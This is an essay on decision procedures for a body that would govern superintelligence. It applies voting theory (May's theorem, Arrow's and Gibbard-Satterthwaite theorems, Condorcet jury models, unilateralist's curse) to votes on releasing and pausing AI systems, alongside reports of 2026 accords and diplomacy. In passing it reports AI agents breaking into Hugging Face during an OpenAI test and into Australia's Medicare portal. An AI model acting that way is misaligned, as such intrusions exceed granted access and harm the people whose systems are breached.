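# Voting Rules and Decision Procedures for a Body That Governs Superintelligence

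## The decisions to be taken and who takes them now

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. Some governments and researchers want an organisation to have authority over such systems. It would need a list of who may vote and a voting rule, which is a procedure for turning members' ballots into one result. No international body of this kind exists. For now, the companies that build the most advanced systems decide about them largely on their own. Evidence on how an international body might decide comes from voting theory, organisations that govern other things, and these companies.

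American officials use the word far more loosely. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Görgen (2026), in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*, points out that the order defines the new term exactly as existing law defines the old one, and gives the President's science adviser 60 days to propose another definition to Congress. The definition matters because it determines what a governing body has authority over. The American definition would probably cover a spam filter, while the strict one might cover no existing system. Many proposals instead use the term "frontier" models, meaning the most capable ones of the day.

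### What there is to decide

A developer first decides whether to train an advanced system and how much computing power to use. *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026), written by the head of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns for strict controls, calls for governments to license systems before they are trained and again before they are released. It also calls for a halt to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

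Somebody then has to decide who tests the system, how much access the testers get, and how tightly they confine the system during the tests. Testing can cause harm before anyone decides whether to release the system. In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a large public platform for AI models, during a test that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was running. A body with authority only over release would have had no say in how that test was run.

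A release decision, a decision to let people use a system outside testing, usually involves more than two options. The developer can offer the system to a few vetted customers, to everyone with some abilities switched off, or without restriction. Publishing the weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the model, is a further step. It is irreversible in practice, because anyone who downloads the weights can run and alter the model, and nobody can recall the copies. A developer that withholds a system can still release it later.

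Someone also decides what values the system gets, such as what it refuses to do and whose instructions prevail when a user and the developer disagree. Someone decides when to pause training or use, and what must be true before work resumes. The choice of values differs somewhat from the rest because it may not have a right answer, whereas there is a right answer to whether a model will stay within its permissions, even if nobody knows it yet. Voters who agree about every test result may still disagree about what the model should value. A procedure that works well for one of these questions could work badly for the other.

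### Five choices and a few terms

The founders of any governing body make five choices. They decide who votes (states, company directors, experts or a random sample of citizens) and whether votes are weighted equally or by population or contribution. They also choose the voting rule, who sets the options and the order in which they come to a vote, and which questions the body decides.

In an ordinary company, shareholders elect the directors and have one vote for every share they own. The directors can decide almost any question about the business by majority, with one vote each. They also appoint a chief executive, whose staff usually prepare what the board considers. Rules like these tend to last because anyone who wants to change them has to do so under the rules already in force.

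The voting rule needs some vocabulary. The examples here suppose fifteen members, all of whom vote on a motion to release a system.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | More than half of the votes cast | Eight votes carry the motion |
| Supermajority | A required share above one half and below all | Under a two-thirds rule the motion needs ten votes |
| Unanimity | Every vote | Fourteen in favour and one against: the motion fails |
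| Veto | One member's ability to block a decision alone | Fourteen want release, the one member with a veto votes no, and the motion fails |
| Default | What happens if a motion fails | The motion falls short and the system stays unreleased |

If five of the fifteen members abstain, six votes are a simple majority of the ten cast, but a majority of all members still requires eight.

Unanimity gives every member a veto, including a member with an obvious interest in the result. Some organisations limit this veto. The body that serves the OECD's Anti-Bribery Convention uses a rule of consensus minus one for its assessments of individual countries, so a country cannot block a critical report on itself by objecting alone. A former OECD chief of staff, writing in IPS Journal, presents that body as a model for the independent technical body that an international AI institution would need.

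The default, meaning what happens if no motion passes, can decide the outcome. Suppose nine of the fifteen members favour release, six oppose it, and a motion needs a two-thirds majority, or ten votes. If the system stays unreleased by default, the motion is "release the system", which fails with nine votes, and the system is not released. If the system will be released unless the body stops it, the motion is "withhold the system", which fails with six votes, and the system is released. Under a simple majority, the system would be released in both cases.

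Social choice theory treats a voting rule as a function that takes one ballot from each voter, $b_1,\dots,b_n$, and returns a collective decision, $f(b_1,\dots,b_n)$. Theorists define conditions that a fair or reliable rule might satisfy and prove which of them are compatible. Anonymity, for example, requires that the result stay the same if two voters swap ballots, so a veto for one named member violates it. Neutrality requires that the rule treat the options alike, and a two-thirds rule with a default deliberately violates it by favoring the default. Some theorists study how to combine preferences, while others study how often a group will answer a factual question correctly. Both usually start from a fixed list of voters and a fixed list of options, so the theory is more useful for choosing a voting rule than for deciding who should vote or which questions the body should handle.

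### Companies decide, with voluntary checks

Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the companies that build frontier models also do much of the testing themselves, which can leave a developer as the main judge of its own product. Suppose a company's internal tests show a new model straying outside the limits set for it, and the company shelves the release. That decision may be right, but the same company ran the tests, judged the results and chose to hold back, and it could also reverse the decision on its own judgement.

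Görgen, a sharp critic of the companies, relays a New York Times report that OpenAI employees had warned management, months before the Hugging Face break-in, that it was not monitoring new models adequately during tests. Managers replied that the tests had to move quickly to meet the release schedule. On this account, the employees had no power to delay, and the schedule in effect decided the matter. Görgen also recounts that an OpenAI agent broke into the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health system, in June. The company learned of it in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, through a public mailbox. OpenAI's handling of that disclosure is a poor precedent for any outside body that would vote on releases, because such a body would depend on the companies for much of its information.

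The US government has some view of these decisions but no vote on them. In June 2026 Trump ordered a voluntary scheme under which the government examines frontier models before their public release, according to *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring. Officials finished the framework by the August deadline. The White House would not say whether it planned to publish the framework, and Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* noted that firms that had not been briefed might have to decide whether to opt in without having seen it.

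On 29 September, Trump and executives of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed a second voluntary arrangement, the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Business Standard, the accord has four layers. Each company agrees to monitor its models during training and deployment, empower an internal team to check whether the monitoring works, engage an external auditor or evaluator, and name an independent board committee to receive the reports and ensure that the company fixes the problems they reveal. The accord does not provide for a common auditor or a single testing method. Its signatories acknowledge that governments may later write the measures into law, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*.

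The accord settles little about the five choices. It directs bad news to the board committee but sets no level of risk at which the committee must stop a release and no rule for how it votes. Görgen mainly objects that no public authority receives the reports or can impose a sanction. That seems right, though it somewhat understates the auditor's value. Directors who released a system despite a bad outside report would at least have done so knowingly, and a later law could require the same report to go to a regulator.

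The accord's signatories agreed to deadlines after meeting officials on 3 December, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. They made a weaker commitment on the board committee, which they "will aim to" have meet by 31 January 2027.

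Görgen reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have been in talks since July about a self-regulatory body, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which they hope to launch by early 2027. Among other things, it would define how companies report incidents. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees that the companies would have to create it without the government. If created, it would be the companies' first joint decision-making body and would face all five choices itself.

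### The argument over an international body

On 21 September 2026 the President of Finland, Alexander Stubb, and the Prime Minister of Norway, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), a joint appeal for stronger oversight. It appeared with 22 signatures, from leaders of 20 countries and the President of the European Commission. It stayed open for more, and IPS Journal later counted more than 20 countries besides the two sponsors. The signatories want mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluators with enough access to judge the risks. They are more cautious about a new institution, asking UN member states to "explore creating" one that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when systems cross capability thresholds.

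Støre compared the institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which oversees nuclear safety and non-proliferation, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The comparison suggests the scale of the ambition, but the call contains no membership list, voting weights or voting rule, and convening states does not in itself give them the power to decide anything. The thresholds are also undecided, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), which adds that the United States, China, Britain and France did not sign. Russia did not sign either, so at its launch the call had the backing of none of the five states with a veto in the UN Security Council.

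Even a willing group of states would have to work out whom to send. An article in IPS Journal contrasts AI with banking, where the Basel Committee, a forum of bank supervisors, works because its members hold roughly the same job at home. Few countries have an AI ministry, and none of those ministries can investigate or punish a company. The UN's new bodies do not fill the gap, because they make no decisions about particular AI systems. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum where governments discuss AI, which first met in Geneva in July, and the Independent International Scientific Panel, which reports to them on risks and opportunities.

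The sharpest opposition came two days after the Finnish and Norwegian launch, at a Security Council meeting on AI. Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face briefed the Council and called for international cooperation and common testing standards. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the Council that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme of control of superintelligence". Yeni Şafak's *US 'totally rejects' globalist controls on superintelligence at UN* reports that he argued legislators should regulate country by country, on behalf of their own people. The American delegation had already taken this position at a summit in India in February, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026).

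Kratsios has a serious point about accountability, since American voters can remove their legislators and could not remove the members of a world body. But the risk crosses borders. Australians had no vote on how OpenAI tested or confined the agent that entered their health portal, and they still would have none under country-by-country regulation, though Australia could shut the company out of its market. Kratsios also told the Council that nobody can govern a technology they do not understand. As IPS Journal's contributor replies, that is a reason to give a governing body expertise and a budget, and it applies equally to a national legislature.

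Washington has been more willing to talk to Beijing. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that in late September the two governments agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November. Before Trump's November trip to China, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would share good practice in testing advanced models and set up a direct channel for warnings about serious incidents, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes that agreement. In the official Chinese account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control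 AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi spoke more generally of joint work to keep AI under human control.

In a dialogue between two governments, each can veto any joint action, even without a written voting rule, because a majority of two requires both. Neither has a vote on what the other does alone, including the release of a new model by one of the other's companies.

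## How large a majority should a release require?

A body with nine or fifteen members must choose how many votes a release requires, unlike two governments that can act only together. On a yes-or-no motion to release a system, this threshold is the main part of the voting rule. Some arguments about the threshold treat the vote as a conflict of preferences with no correct answer, while others treat it as a judgement of fact about whether the system is safe. A release decision involves both, and the two kinds of argument can lead to different thresholds.

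### The case for simple majority

The best-known argument for simple majority is a theorem from May (1952), *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, which proved that with two options, simple majority is the only rule that satisfies four conditions. In the notation of Hansen (2009), *Kenneth O. May*, applied to a release motion, the ballot $D_i$ is 1 if member $i$ prefers release, −1 if the member prefers to withhold the system, and 0 if the member is indifferent. The group's decision $f(D_1,\dots,D_n)$ takes the same three values, with 0 for a tie. Prasad (2019), *Rational group decision-making*, lists the conditions as decisiveness, anonymity, neutrality and positive responsiveness. Decisiveness means that every set of ballots leads to exactly one result, which may be a tie. Neutrality, for these ballots, means that the result reverses if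 every member reverses their ballot. Positive responsiveness means that if the result is a tie or a release, and one member moves towards release while nobody else changes, the new result is release.

The proof starts from anonymity, which means that only the number of ballots of each kind matters. If equal numbers favour and oppose release, reversing every ballot leaves those numbers unchanged, so the result is unchanged too. Neutrality requires the same reversal to flip the result, so the result must be a tie. By positive responsiveness, one more vote for release breaks the tie in favour of release, and further votes for release keep that result. The same argument applies, with the sides swapped, to a majority against release.

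A body that requires seven votes of nine to release a system meets three of the conditions but not neutrality. If five members favour release and four oppose it, the system stays unreleased, and it still stays unreleased if all nine reverse their votes. The body could try to keep neutrality by requiring seven votes for either result and declaring a tie otherwise, but it would then lose positive responsiveness, since a sixth vote for release would not break the tie. It would also gain very little, because the system is either available to the public or not during a tie, so somebody would still have to choose a default.

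May's theorem is a good argument for simple majority only if there is no reason to treat release and withholding differently. One obvious reason to treat them differently is that nobody can recall a system's weights once they are public.

The Rae-Taylor theorem, named after the political scientists Douglas Rae and Michael Taylor, supports simple majority on other grounds, which Prasad classes as utilitarian. Suppose a new member does not know which future motions she will support, is as likely to vote yes as no, and wants the results to match her vote as often as possible. Simple majority serves her best because the larger group always wins, so on every motion at least as many members get their way as under any other rule. If nine members vote as if by tossing coins, each is on the winning side 64% of the time under simple majority, 55% under a seven-vote threshold and just over 50% under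 unanimity.

This argument assumes that an unwanted release and an unwanted delay are equally bad for the member who loses the vote. If some members fear a release far more than others resent a delay, counting how many got their way ignores that difference.

In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock allowed for some defeats being more harmful than others. They asked what threshold a person would choose before knowing which decisions were coming. The harm she expects from decisions taken against her wishes, $E(k)$, falls as the number of votes needed, $k$, rises. It reaches zero at unanimity because she can then block anything. The time and bargaining needed to assemble $k$ votes, $D(k)$, rise with $k$, most steeply near unanimity, where each remaining holdout can demand concessions for agreeing. The best threshold minimises $E(k)+D(k)$. It need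 not be a simple majority, and she should want a larger majority the more harm a decision could do to the people who lose the vote.

That seems to favour a high threshold for releasing dangerous systems, and I think the basic point survives.

But $E(k)$ falls to zero at unanimity only if doing nothing harms nobody. Under unanimity, a country waiting for a system that would speed up its medical research is harmed whenever one other member blocks the release. A lower threshold removes the single-member veto, but it also lets through more releases that some members oppose. A body therefore has to weigh the risk of releasing an unsafe system against the risk of withholding a safe one.

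### Nine members judge one system

Suppose that nine members vote on a system that is either safe or unsafe. Each of them approves a safe system with probability 0.8 and an unsafe one with probability 0.3, independently of the others. The chance that at least $k$ of them approve is

$$\sum_{j=k}^{9}\binom{9}{j}p^{j}(1-p)^{9-j},$$

where $p$ is 0.8 or 0.3. Suppose also that one system in ten is unsafe. The last column of the table shows how many times as bad as a wrongful delay an unsafe release must be for each threshold to be the best one.

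| Votes needed | Safe systems approved | Unsafe systems approved | Best when an unsafe release is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 98% | 9.9% | 0.9 to 8 times as bad |
| 6 | 91% | 2.5% | 8 to 75 times as bad |
| 7 | 74% | 0.43% | 75 to 700 times as bad |
| 8 | 44% | 0.043% | 700 to 6,600 times as bad |
| 9 | 13% | 0.002% | 6,600 to 61,000 times as bad |

The last column follows from what the body should do when exactly $k$ members approve. Before the vote, the odds that the system is safe are 9 to 1. Five approvals and four rejections multiply those odds by $(0.8/0.3)^5(0.2/0.7)^4$, or about 0.9, which lowers them only slightly, to 8.1 to 1. At those odds, release is the better choice only if an unsafe release is less than 8.1 times as bad as a wrongful delay. Each member who switches from no to yes multiplies the odds by another 9.3, so this limit rises to about 75 with six approvals and 700 with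 seven.

The ranges are wide, so members who disagree about the stakes can still agree on how many votes to require. If one member puts the ratio at 100 and another at 600, both should want seven votes. Above a ratio of about 61,000, even nine approvals would not justify release. Members who believe an unsafe system could kill a large part of humanity may well put the ratio that high, and they would need better tests or more independent judges before any vote could justify release.

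These figures also depend on guesses about the systems and the members. If only one system in a hundred were unsafe, requiring six votes would be better than requiring five only if an unsafe release were at least about 89 times as bad as a delay. If the members were worse at spotting danger and approved half of all unsafe systems, the best rule would require eight votes instead of seven when an unsafe release was 100 times as bad as a delay. Members who rely on the same test report will tend to make the same mistakes, which makes a large majority less informative than the table implies.

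Ben-Yashar and Nitzan (1997), in *The optimal decision rule for fixed-size committees in dichotomous choice situations*, derived the general rule, which allows members to differ in ability. Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich (2002), in *Which Voting Rules Elicit Informative Voting?*, give a version with a proof. Let $x_i$ be 1 if member $i$ votes for release and −1 if not. Let $a_i$ be the probability that the member approves a safe system and $r_i$ the probability that the member rejects an unsafe one. Let $\pi$ be the share of systems that are unsafe, and $C$ the cost of an unsafe release divided by the cost of a wrongful delay. The body should release the system if

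$$\sum_i w_i x_i \ge q,\qquad w_i=\ln\frac{a_i r_i}{(1-a_i)(1-r_i)},$$

$$q=2\ln\frac{\pi C}{1-\pi}+\sum_i \ln\frac{r_i(1-r_i)}{a_i(1-a_i)}.$$

In the nine-member example, every weight $w_i$ is 2.23, and with $C=100$ the quota $q$ is 7.26. A six-to-three vote gives a sum of 6.7, which falls short, and a seven-to-two vote gives 11.2, which passes.

When members are equally able, their weights are equal and the best rule is an ordinary threshold. According to *Are qualified majority rules special?*, that threshold depends on the initial bias towards the status quo, the members' ability and their number. More able members have larger weights. A member who is right nine times in ten about both safe and unsafe systems would have a weight of 4.39, almost two votes in this example. A body could estimate such abilities only from a record of past judgements about systems whose safety later became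 clear, and a new body would have no such record.

### When any one member can release alone

Today any developer with a sufficiently advanced system can release it without the others' agreement. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, showed why this leads to too many harmful actions even if everyone means well. If any one of the nine members could release a system alone, an unsafe system would stay unreleased only if all nine judged it correctly. The chance of that is $0.7^9$, or 4%, so the system would be released 96% of the time. The same nine members voting by simple majority would release it 9.9% of the time.

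In their model an action has a true value $V^*$, which may be negative, and each of $N$ agents sees that value plus a random error with cumulative distribution $F$. An agent wrongly judges a harmful action to be worthwhile with probability $p=1-F(-V^*)$, and at least one agent does so with probability

$$P=1-(1-p)^N=1-F(-V^*)^N.$$

If the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and the true value is −1, a single agent wrongly goes ahead about 16% of the time. With four agents, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50%. Adding agents makes the average estimate more accurate, but it also pushes the highest estimate, which determines whether anyone acts, further above the true value.

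A developer could correct for this without a vote by asking what follows if it alone thinks release is a good idea. In the nine-member example, a system that one member approves and eight reject has about a 0.1% chance of being safe. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can usually do such calculations, because human reasoning only roughly approximates the ideal that the method assumes, and people can seldom express the value of an action as a single number. Handing the decision to one arbitrary person, such as the tallest, also removes the bias towards action, but in the nine-member case that person would still release 30% of unsafe systems. A majority vote does better because it follows the middle opinion. In Bostrom and colleagues' simulation with five agents, it did almost as well as someone who knew the true value would.

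Bostrom and colleagues also acknowledge that many people who defied their colleagues turned out to be right, such as Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply on an online forum, builds on this concession to defend acting alone. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people may remember the successes better, and that strong pressure to conform may once have held back too many good initiatives, so that some unilateral action restored the balance. The second explanation offers little support for unilateral AI releases, because the pressure on a developer comes mostly from competitors and investors, and it favours release.

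The same mathematics is an argument against vetoes. Bostrom and colleagues say the original problem arises in reverse when one agent can block an action alone, and they cite the vetoes of the Security Council's permanent members. If any of nine members can block a release, the most pessimistic one decides, and in the example the body withholds 87% of safe systems.

### Unanimity and strategic voting

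Unanimity lets through only 0.002% of unsafe systems if members vote according to their own individual judgments, so a supporter of the rule might accept that drawback. But Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, argued that members who think about when their votes matter will not vote this way. They modelled juries that need unanimity to convict, and showed that the rule can lead to many wrongful convictions as well as many wrongful acquittals. A larger jury may even convict an innocent defendant more often than a smaller one.

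In a release vote, releasing the system is like convicting the defendant, and an unsafe system is like an innocent defendant. Under unanimity, a member's vote changes the result only if all eight others approve. Suppose a member doubts that the system is safe and believes that the others vote sincerely. If all eight approve, the odds that the system is safe are about 6,600 to 1, even after she counts her own doubt. She should then vote yes even if she thinks an unsafe release is 100 times as bad as a wrongful delay. But every other doubter can reason the same way, and if they vote yes too, eight approvals are weaker evidence of safety than she assumed.

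The members reach an equilibrium, in which nobody gains by changing their own strategy, when each doubter votes yes about 36% of the time. Unanimity then approves 29% of safe systems and 0.47% of unsafe ones, and the latter rate is about 240 times what it would be under sincere voting. A seven-vote threshold with sincere voting does better on both counts, approving 74% of safe systems and 0.43% of unsafe ones. If the body doubles to eighteen equally able members, unanimity does even worse, approving 26% of safe systems and 0.54% of unsafe ones.

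If strategic members consider an unsafe release 100 times as bad as a delay, they are right to accept some extra unsafe releases in return for more safe ones, and their votes partly correct a threshold that is too high. If they considered it 10,000 times as bad, a member who doubted that a release was safe would vote no, and unanimity would work as its supporters intend. The problem arises when a body requires unanimity but its members do not consider the stakes high enough to justify it.

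Founders may be able to choose a threshold without predicting whether members will vote strategically. *First and Second Best Voting Rules in Committees* (Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich, 2007) proves that the best threshold is the same whether members vote sincerely, strategically or in some mixture, provided that they want the same outcome and choose their strategies to achieve it. The result holds even if members differ in ability, but it can fail if they have degrees of confidence, because each member then also chooses how sure to be before voting yes. Members of a real body would certainly have degrees of confidence, so the result offers founders some reassurance but does not settle the question.

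Experiments support the theory's predictions about individual votes more clearly than its predictions about group decisions. *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000) reports a laboratory version of the jury problem with groups of three or six people. The experimenters varied whether conviction needed a majority or unanimity, and whether members could deliberate before voting. Under unanimity, a large fraction of participants voted for the equivalent of conviction even though their private information pointed to innocence, roughly as Feddersen and Pesendorfer predicted. Group decisions matched the predictions less closely. It is therefore reasonable to expect some strategic voting under unanimity, but to place less trust in the model's exact error rates.

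Discussion before the vote could also make unanimity work well. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) adds communication and mistrials to the jury model and identifies conditions under which sincere voting is an equilibrium and unanimity outperforms every other voting rule. Members who share their evidence before voting no longer have to guess one another's evidence from their votes. If the body failed to agree, it could send the system back for more tests and vote again, which is a fairly natural counterpart to a mistrial.

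How much this helps depends on whether members speak openly. Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich note that people may keep unpopular views to themselves, and that less experienced members may defer too much to eloquent ones. According to *Judging the Jury Vote* (Chen, 2002), Feddersen himself doubted that requiring unanimity encourages discussion as well as some had thought.

Unanimity is also a problem when members have different interests. Suppose one of the nine votes against every release because delay helps a company in its own country, and the other eight vote sincerely. Under unanimity, the body never approves a release. With a threshold of seven, the body is more cautious than its founders intended, but it still approves 50% of safe systems, down from 74%, and 0.13% of unsafe ones.

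### Motions to release and motions to pause

All of these thresholds apply to a motion to release a system that otherwise stays unreleased. A body would also have to vote on whether to pause a system already in use, and a high threshold for pausing makes it harder to stop an unsafe system. Suppose that a pause also needs seven votes of nine, and that each member votes for one whenever they judge the system unsafe, which they do with probability 0.7 if it is unsafe and 0.2 if it is safe. The motion to pause an unsafe system then fails 54% of the time, whereas the same threshold allows the release of only 0.43% of unsafe systems.

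Either motion needs seven votes, so the default stands when neither side has them. A developer who can get a system into use before the body first votes on it therefore gains a large advantage.

A body that wanted to be as cautious about keeping a system in use as about releasing it would let three of its nine members order a pause, so that a system stayed in use only while at least seven judged it safe. This rule would pause 99.6% of unsafe systems, but also 26% of safe ones. Interrupting a safe system that hospitals or power companies rely on may do more harm than delaying its first release. If that made leaving an unsafe system in use 10 times as harmful as pausing a safe one, instead of 100 times, and one system in ten was still unsafe, the table's threshold for keeping a system in use would fall from seven votes to six, and a pause would need four votes.

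## Choosing among more than two options

A threshold for release works only on a yes-or-no motion. A governing body would usually choose among at least three options: full release (R), restricted release to a few vetted customers (T), and hold (H), which keeps the system unreleased. With three options, several voting rules could reasonably be called majority rule, and they can produce different decisions from the same ballots.

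### One set of delegates, three results

Suppose 100 delegates rank the options. Forty rank them R, T, H. Another 35 rank them H, T, R, and the remaining 25 rank them T, H, R.

Under plurality voting, each delegate votes for one option, and the option with the most votes wins. Here full release wins, although 60 delegates rank it last. A two-round runoff eliminates restricted release, which has the fewest first choices. Its 25 supporters then switch to the hold option, which wins.

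Pairwise voting compares the options two at a time. Restricted release beats each of the others, which makes it the Condorcet winner. The Borda count gives an option two points for each member who ranks it first and one for each who ranks it second. Restricted release also wins under this rule, because nobody ranks it last.

| Rule | Count | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | R 40, H 35, T 25 | Full release |
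| Two-round runoff | H 60, R 40 in the second round | Hold |
| Pairwise majorities | T beats R 60–40 and H 65–35 | Restricted release |
| Borda count | T 125, H 95, R 80 | Restricted release |

If the founders also required a two-thirds majority to depart from the default, the system would stay unreleased, because restricted release would get only 65 votes against hold, two short of the 67 needed.

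In approval voting, each delegate marks every option they accept instead of ranking them, and the option with the most marks wins. The delegates' rankings alone do not determine the result, because a delegate who ranks the options R, T, H can honestly mark only R, or both R and T. With the same 100 delegates, any of the three options can win.

| Which options delegates mark | R | T | H | Result |
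|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone marks only their first choice | 40 | 25 | 35 | Full release |
| Everyone marks their first two choices | 40 | 100 | 60 | Restricted release |
| Those who rank T first mark T and H; the rest mark only their first choice | 40 | 25 | 60 | Hold |

First choices and approvals can diverge just as sharply among real voters. Prasad compared two questions in polls of Republican voters before the party chose its 2016 presidential candidate. From July 2015 onwards, Donald Trump always led when voters named their top choice, usually with 20 to 30%. When voters marked every candidate they were willing to support, he never came first. In the last two polls before he secured the nomination, he came fourth of four and tied for last of three. Poll respondents have little reason to answer strategically, so we can't infer from these figures who would have won a real approval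 election.

### When majorities go round in a circle

Restricted release could be called the majority's choice because it beat both rivals, but sometimes no option beats all the others. Suppose the delegates form three equal blocs. The first ranks the options full release, restricted release, hold; the second ranks them restricted release, hold, full release; and the third ranks them hold, full release, restricted release. Two blocs prefer full release to restricted release, two prefer restricted release to hold, and two prefer hold to full release. This is called a Condorcet cycle. Whatever the body chooses, two thirds of the delegates would prefer a particular alternative, and whoever sets the order of pairwise votes can determine the winner.

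The third bloc ranks the two extremes ahead of the compromise. A bloc might do this if its member states' companies and agencies would not be on the list of vetted customers. Such states would rather nobody used the system, but if somebody is going to use it, they would rather have it themselves than watch only their rivals gain from it.

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether some better procedure could always avoid such cycles. He considered procedures that take one ranking from each of $n$ people, with ties allowed, and return a collective comparison of the options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets out five conditions on such a procedure:

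- Unrestricted domain: it accepts every possible combination of individual rankings.
- Social ordering: the result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- Weak Pareto: if everyone strictly prefers $x$ to $y$, the collective ranking puts $x$ above $y$.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no person whose strict preferences the collective ranking always follows, whatever the others prefer.
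- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the collective ranking of $x$ and $y$ depends only on how each person ranks $x$ against $y$.

Arrow proved that if there are more than two options and finitely many people, no procedure satisfies all five.

Pairwise majority voting fails social ordering, as the three blocs show. Plurality fails independence because if the 25 delegates who rank restricted release first moved hold into first place, hold would now beat full release 60 to 40, even though none of the 100 delegates had changed their view of those two options. The Borda count also fails independence. If the 35 delegates who rank hold first moved restricted release from second place to last, hold would overtake restricted release by 95 points to 90, although nobody had changed their view of those two options.

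A body could weaken one condition slightly by requiring only that strict collective preferences never form a cycle. Then $x$ could tie with $y$, and $y$ with $z$, even though $x$ beats $z$. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Allan Gibbard showed that the only rules left under this weaker condition are oligarchies. In an oligarchy, some group of members gets its way whenever it is unanimous, and each member of the group can block any strict collective preference. Founders who object to permanent vetoes would gain little from this change.

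Arrow's theorem does not establish that government by the will of the people is incoherent, although some political theorists, following William Riker, draw that conclusion from it. The theorem does not apply to simple majority voting between two options, and it does not imply that problems arise with every set of ballots. It also covers only procedures that use rankings and ignore how strongly people feel. Arrow excluded strength of feeling because he thought it could not be meaningfully compared between people, an assumption that later theorists have relaxed.

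### Why honest ballots cannot be guaranteed

A governing body needs to choose one option and doesn't need a complete ranking. But a different theorem, which Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in the 1970s, also limits rules for choosing a single option. Prasad calls it probably the most important theorem in social science.

Suppose that each of finitely many voters may submit any strict ranking $P_i$, and that a rule $f$ always picks a single winner without using chance. Suppose also that at least three options can win under some set of ballots. Then either one voter is a dictator, whose favourite among those options always wins, or there are situations in which some voter $i$ prefers the result of a false ranking $P_i'$:

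$$f(P_1,\dots,P_i',\dots,P_n)\;P_i\;f(P_1,\dots,P_i,\dots,P_n).$$

In the runoff among the 100 delegates, for example, hold wins if everyone votes honestly, and it is the last choice of the 40 delegates who want full release. If eight of those 40 vote for restricted release in the first round, full release drops out with 32 votes, and restricted release advances with 33 and beats hold 65 to 35. Seven would not be enough, so once seven have switched, the eighth can change the decision alone.

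The theorem rules out a guarantee that voting honestly is always the best strategy. It does not imply that voting dishonestly usually helps, or that delegates will know enough about one another's votes to do it well. In this example, they would need a fairly accurate forecast of the first round. The theorem also does not cover votes between two options. Under a simple threshold, a member who prefers release never gains by voting against it, at least if the vote is a matter of preference and members have nothing to infer from one another's judgements.

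Gibbard proved a broader version of the theorem that also covers approval ballots, which are not rankings. If a voting rule has three or more possible results and no dictator, some voter can have preferences for which no single ballot is best however the others vote. Under approval voting, the number of options that voter should approve depends on which options have a chance of winning.

### When the options lie on one line

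Both theorems assume that delegates might rank the options in any order. The Scottish economist Duncan Black found that much of the difficulty disappears if every delegate judges the options by their position on one line. For a release decision, the line could run from least to most cautious: full release, restricted release, hold. Preferences are single-peaked if each delegate has a favourite point on the line and likes options less the further they lie from it in either direction. With three options, this means that nobody ranks the middle one last.

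If preferences are single-peaked and the number of voters is odd, pairwise majorities never form a cycle, and the median voter's favourite beats every other option. The 100 delegates have two median voters, the 50th and 51st, but the result is the same because both favour restricted release. Forty delegates favour full release, the next 25 along the line favour restricted release, and the other 35 favour hold.

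Placing the options on a line also avoids the problem of strategic voting identified by the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem. Suppose each delegate reports only a favourite and the body adopts the median. A delegate who wants hold but falsely reports full release will either leave the median unchanged or move it further from hold.

The three blocs of the Condorcet cycle do not fit on any such line, because whichever option goes in the middle, one bloc ranks it last. Morreau (2025), in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*, suggests checking this by trying each order in turn.

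A small group can break the pattern. Suppose that 11 of the 35 delegates who rank hold first prefer full release to a restricted release that excludes their countries. Full release now beats restricted release 51 to 49, restricted release still beats hold 65 to 35, and hold still beats full release 60 to 40. This is a cycle, even though the other 89 delegates have single-peaked preferences.

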